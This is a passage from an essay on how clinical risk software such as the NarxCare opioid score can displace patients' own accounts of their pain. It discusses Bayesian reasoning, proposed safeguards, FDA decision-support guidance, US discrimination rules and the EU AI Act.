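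The reply is that a doctor can give a patient's word its proper weight and still ask for more evidence, as doctors routinely do with patients they trust. A doctor who believes that a man fell on his wrist and heard a crack will still order an X-ray before putting on a cast. The man has no reason to feel insulted, since his account is the reason for the X-ray and the doctor needs to know where the bone is broken.

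Both points are right, and a calculation shows how to tell the two situations apart. Suppose a doctor starts out 50% sure that a patient is in severe pain. The patient's report is good evidence and should multiply the odds by four. A tool's result is weaker evidence, and doubles the odds if it agrees with the report or halves them if it disagrees.

| | Tool agrees with her | No tool | Tool disagrees with her |
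|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctor gives her report its proper weight | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| Doctor ignores her report | 67% | 50% | 33% |

If both doctors treat severe pain when they are at least 60% sure of it, both will treat her when the tool agrees with her, so she cannot tell from the treatment which doctor she has. When the tool disagrees or is unavailable, only the doctor who listened will still treat her. A hospital that looked only at cases where a tool had helped patients would therefore not learn whether its doctors had begun to believe them.

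It also matters who has to provide corroboration. If surgeons accept White patients' descriptions of their pain but wait for a high score before accepting Black patients', the extra demand is a sign of a credibility deficit, even if every Black patient eventually gets a high score. The score would still be worth having, since a late operation is better than none, but it wouldn't make surgeons more willing to believe Black patients without it.

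The knee network's predictions are credible only because 2,877 people said how much their knees hurt and the researchers believed them. It is therefore also a little odd for a surgeon to trust the network but not the woman in the room, since the surgeon is still relying on patients' testimony, just not hers. The surgeon may have a reason to do this, because those people had nothing to gain from their answers and individual errors partly cancel out across a large group. But while their reports are good evidence of how much knees like hers usually hurt, they are much weaker evidence than her own report of how much her knee hurts.

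## What would protect a patient's account when a tool is used?

Ruth's doctor needed to ask her why she had used four pharmacies. Some proposed protections would make doctors more likely to ask such questions, or give patients a chance to explain without being asked. Others would change the tool.

### Hearing the patient first

A clinic could hide the score until the doctor has recorded both the patient's account and the doctor's own estimate of the risk. The score could not then influence the doctor's first questions, and anyone reviewing the decision later could see how far it had changed the doctor's mind. Bamboo Health, however, encourages clinicians to look at NarxCare early in the appointment.

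In the skin experiment, physicians who read explanations deferred less to the tool when they answered before seeing its advice, but they were no more accurate. In some earlier research, advice helped only when people saw it before answering. Having doctors answer first may therefore lose some of a good tool's benefit. That risk seems worth taking with an opioid score that is usually wrong when it flags someone, but it is harder to justify with software that finds early cancers better than the doctor does.

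Speaking first would not have been enough for Ruth, because she had no idea that pharmacies mattered. After seeing the score, the doctor also has to tell the patient what raised it and ask her to explain. If a tool flags 135 of a clinic's 1,000 patients in a year, five extra minutes with each would take about 11 hours. A clinic could probably find that time, though it would come out of appointments that are already short.

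Software could also prompt doctors to write down why they refused or stopped a drug after a flag, including what the patient said about it. In the mPROVEN trial, doctors are prompted for reasons only when they prescribe. Some doctors would type only "discussed with patient", so someone would have to read a sample of the answers.

### Telling patients, and letting them reply

Kathryn and Adams learnt about their scores from doctors, and Amirault learnt about hers from a Facebook group. If clinics always told patients when software had rated them and what data it had used, patients could offer facts that nobody had thought to ask for. This would take little effort, but a high "overdose risk" score may frighten or insult someone in no particular danger, so the doctor should also say how often such scores are wrong.

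Disclosure achieves little if the person scored can't act on it, as Glenn Rodriguez found. A patient who contests a score needs to quickly reach someone with the authority to set it aside, because she may run out of medication while she waits.

Factual mistakes are the easiest to fix. States can correct their prescription records, and US privacy rules let patients ask a provider to amend a medical record. If the provider refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, and the provider must include at least a summary of it when disclosing the disputed information. But Ruth's record was accurate, so she would need to add an explanation beside the score, such as "usual pharmacy out of stock, confirmed by phone", so that the next clinic can see why she used four pharmacies.

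With a right to reply, people would also learn what to say. Once it is widely known that using extra pharmacies raises the score, someone who misuses opioids can prepare a story about shortages. Clinics could give more weight to explanations they can check, but a woman who changed pharmacies because the staff at the first one humiliated her may have only her word for it.

Open notes already give American patients part of this protection. A patient who reads her notes may find the word "claims", or notice that the draft left out something important, and ask for a correction before a colleague or a language model uses the note. This helps only people who read their notes and feel able to complain. Some who find disparaging words may withdraw from care. Clinicians may also stop writing such words but still doubt the patient, as Beach and colleagues suspect has happened with "drug seeking". A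 score that appears only on the prescribing screen may never reach the notes.

### Testing the tool on the patients it will rate

Outside validation means someone other than the maker tests a tool on patients like those it will be used on. It would help stop clinicians from giving a flag more weight than it deserves. This protection has the best evidence behind it, because such tests have found serious weaknesses. Seven years after Epic introduced its high-risk rating, Hooker and colleagues showed that the rating was right only about 7% of the time.

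The main cost is the number of patients needed. About 0.34% of the patients in that study had the outcome within a year, so a practice with 10,000 similar patients would expect about 34 cases. Suppose researchers want to measure a sensitivity of about 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence:

cases needed = 1.96² × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

They would have to follow about 115,000 patients for a year, and several times as many to check each racial group separately. A single clinic can't do this, but a large health system or a state could.

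Validation can't catch a mistake that also appears in the test records, as in the endometriosis example. Even an accurate tool may have no information about shortages at Ruth's pharmacy.

### Choosing what to predict

Patients could help decide what a tool measures and predicts before anyone builds it. This would address cases where a patient's account is displaced before the appointment because the software has no field for it or was trained on the wrong outcome. The interviews behind the emPHasis-10 questionnaire show that developers can involve patients this early, and the knee network shows that training a tool on patients' reports can be worthwhile.

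Patients might change what a trial measures. The main outcome of the mPROVEN trial, for example, does not include pain, and a panel of patients with chronic pain might well have asked the researchers to measure pain or daily activity too. The researchers would then have to collect answers that hospitals do not routinely record. People with time to sit on panels also may not resemble the patients the tool will rate. The panel would need some power over the decision, which the patients on Carel and Kidd's imagined committee lack.

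### Modesty and solidarity

Rules can require a doctor to ask a question, but they can't make him take the answer seriously, so some proposals focus on how clinicians behave. Epistemic modesty means recognising the limits of what one knows, and a doctor who uses software has to recognise the software's limits too. He might tell Ruth that the program has rated her as high risk but can't record why she changed pharmacies.

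Modesty can also work against the patient, because a doctor who doubts his own judgment may defer to the software even when he shouldn't. He would do better to ask which source has information about the matter in dispute. Software may be better than a doctor at spotting an early cancer, but only Ruth and her pharmacy could explain the shortages.

Pot's idea of epistemic solidarity is more demanding because it requires people to support one another as knowers even when doing so puts them at some disadvantage. A triage nurse who believes a suicidal patient and overrides a low score risks blame. Her hospital could share that risk by promising not to punish staff who override a score and record a sensible reason. This would help when a clinician believes the patient but follows the tool anyway. Patients can show solidarity too, for example by comparing their scores in support groups.

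### When decision software counts as a medical device

American law mostly concerns the tool, and says much less about the conversation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence of safety and effectiveness from software that counts as a medical device. Since 2016, a federal law called the 21st Century Cures Act has exempted software that meets all four criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

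1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

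An X-ray classifier fails the first criterion, so it is a device. An opioid score calculated from prescription records probably meets the first two, so whether it is a device depends on the others.

In January 2026, the FDA changed how it interprets these criteria. The earlier guidance, from September 2022, is still available in Innolitics' transcript, *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*.

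| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific condition | Fails criterion 3, so it is a device | No general statement |
| Software that identifies possible opioid addiction | Listed as a device | Not mentioned |
| Software that gives one specific output | Device | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
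| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |

Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's new guidance on clinical decision support software has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, whereas Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, though it is also discussing new guidance on wellness products. The text of the guidance gives both views some support. The four statutory criteria have not changed, and the FDA still says that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third. But the agency now lists software for which it does not intend to enforce its device requirements, including a tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Faruq and Deoras's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)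 explains that this tool meets every criterion except the third, so it is still a device. Fulmer and Paulsen's *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) reports that the agency had decided against any such enforcement policy in 2022. For risk scores, then, "significant shift" seems the better description.

Some scores are still subject to enforcement after the change, including software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours and software that uses readings from wearable devices to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital care. The maker of an opioid score could argue that its product resembles the tolerated heart tool, since both estimate a future risk from a few known facts. A critic could reply that the link between smoking and heart disease is much better established than the link between overdose and the number of pharmacies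 a patient uses, and that it makes little sense to ask whether a number is the "only clinically appropriate option". The guidance does not settle the matter and is not binding.

Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance had a fair point about the statute, which does not mention risk scores. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee, who thought the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote and was holding back useful software.

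The agency has also moved its discussion of automation bias. In 2022 it treated this bias as a reason to regulate any software that gives one specific answer, because a clinician who sees one "may be less likely to seek out additional information". That describes Ruth's doctor well. The 2026 guidance discusses the bias under the fourth criterion and says that it increases when a decision is urgent. Ruth's doctor was not in an emergency, and he could have had a full description of the score and time to read it, and still not have asked her anything.

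The fourth criterion could nevertheless help patients. The FDA recommends that software identify its inputs, describe in plain language how it was built and tested, and flag missing or unexpected data. For example, a tool that suggests follow-up based on the daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease shows the clinician how many days of data are missing. A score could carry a similar warning that it does not include the patient's reasons for using several pharmacies. The guidance doesn't recommend such a warning, nor does it recommend telling the patient about the tool or asking for her account. The law firm Frier Levitt points out that the guidance also doesn't directly address software that drafts notes.

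### The petitions against NarxCare

In May 2023 Lynn Webster's organisation, the Center for U.S. Policy, asked the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded device, send its maker a warning letter and begin a mandatory recall. The petition came at a favourable time, since the guidance then in force treated risk scores as devices and gave software for identifying opioid addiction as an example. The organisation argued that the scores had deprived many patients of opioids and other controlled drugs. According to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), it also said that doctors feared prosecution for overprescribing if they gave such drugs to someone with a high score.

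The FDA rejected the petition on 21 July 2023. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the grounds were procedural, because the request was "not within the scope" of the petition process. The agency therefore did not rule that NarxCare is safe, or that it is not a device. A lawyer told Axios that a decision for the petitioners could have brought the FDA into conflict with some state laws.

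A patients' group, The Doctor Patient Forum, tried again in March 2025, asking the FDA to classify and regulate NarxCare as a medical device but not requesting a recall. The agency's public list, *CDRH Petitions*, showed no response by the end of April 2026. The list also includes two opposing petitions from 2023 that asked the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance, one of them on the ground that it violated doctors' freedom of speech.

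If the FDA regulated NarxCare, its maker might have to show that the scores are safe and effective. That could benefit patients without giving them any right to see or contest a score.

### Discrimination law

A separate federal rule covers the hospitals, clinics and pharmacies that use these tools, if they receive federal health funding. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) bars them from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through a "patient care decision support tool", which can be anything from a paper flowchart to a language model. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The government counts risk assessment tools among those covered, according to Manatt's *HHS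 Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

These duties were still in force in July 2026. A federal court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, but the federal health department (HHS, 2026) told providers that the core protections remained.

The rule seems to apply to NarxCare's overdose score, because the 2024 version used the patient's sex and age. The score also counted past treatment for opioid addiction, and a patient could argue that this measures disability, because the rule's definition of disability includes a record of a past impairment. If so, a clinic that uses the score would have to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of discrimination, though this may not require much.

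Ruth would get less help, since the number of pharmacies is not a protected characteristic. The duty to look for risky inputs would also miss a language model that ignores race but recommends less care when a note contains the word "claims". The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model, but a patient, who sees only her own case, would first have to discover the pattern.

### The European Union's AI Act

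The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to giving patients a right of reply. Under the Act, medical software is high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that an outside body must assess. It is also high-risk if its use appears on a list that includes emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services. In both cases, the people who oversee the system must be able to disregard its output, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias.

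The rights that matter most to patients cover only the listed uses. Organisations that use such a system to help make decisions about people must tell them so. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role if she thinks the decision harmed her health, safety or basic rights. If triage software contributed to a decision to send a suicidal patient home, the patient could ask what part it had played. A woman whose doctor relied on an X-ray classifier would have no such right under this Act, because the classifier is high-risk only as a medical device. The right to an explanation does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

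Under the Act, the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### When believing the patient does harm

Giving patients' reports more weight can also cause harm. In the 1990s American pain specialists urged doctors to treat pain as "the fifth vital sign" and to take patients' reports of it more seriously. Opioid prescribing rose steeply, and so did overdose deaths. Misleading marketing by drug companies was a major cause, so the deaths do not show that doctors were wrong to believe patients. But even when a doctor assesses a patient's pain correctly, the drug prescribed for it can be fatal.

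A safeguard can allow for this by separating what the doctor believes from what he does. Suppose that prescribing an opioid to someone who will misuse it does harm H, and refusing it to someone who would take it safely does harm R. On average, prescribing does less harm if:

probability of misuse < R ÷ (R + H)

If H is nine times R, the doctor should prescribe when the probability is below 10%. If H is twenty-four times R, perhaps because the patient also takes sedatives, the limit falls to 4%. The table includes the flagged patient discussed earlier, whose credible denial had a likelihood ratio of 0.3. It also includes a doctor who trusts the denial far too much and treats the ratio as 0.05.

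| How the doctor treats her denial | Probability of misuse | Limit of 10% | Limit of 4% |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Ignores it | 17% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Gives it its proper weight | 6% | Prescribe | Refuse |
| Trusts it far too much | 1% | Prescribe | Prescribe |

With the lower limit, a doctor who weighs her denial correctly still refuses to prescribe. He has not wronged her as a knower, although he owes her an explanation and some other treatment for her pain. A doctor who trusts her too much prescribes when he shouldn't. A rule that clinicians must hear, record and weigh what a patient says would guard against giving her account too little weight without encouraging them to trust it too much, whereas a rule that they must act on it would encourage too much trust.

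Patients can also be wrong about what is causing their symptoms. A man with crushing chest pain may insist that it is indigestion, and a doctor who believes him could miss a heart attack. Clinics could treat a report of a new or worsening symptom as a reason to look further, but not cancel a quick, safe test just because the patient says the problem is minor. This would lead to some unnecessary tests, a few of which would cause harm.

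Doctors often have more choices than yes or no. Ruth's doctor could have given her a week's supply and some naloxone, rung her old pharmacy, and asked her to come back with the remaining tablets. If he had still been unsure by then, he would at least have had some evidence about Ruth herself.
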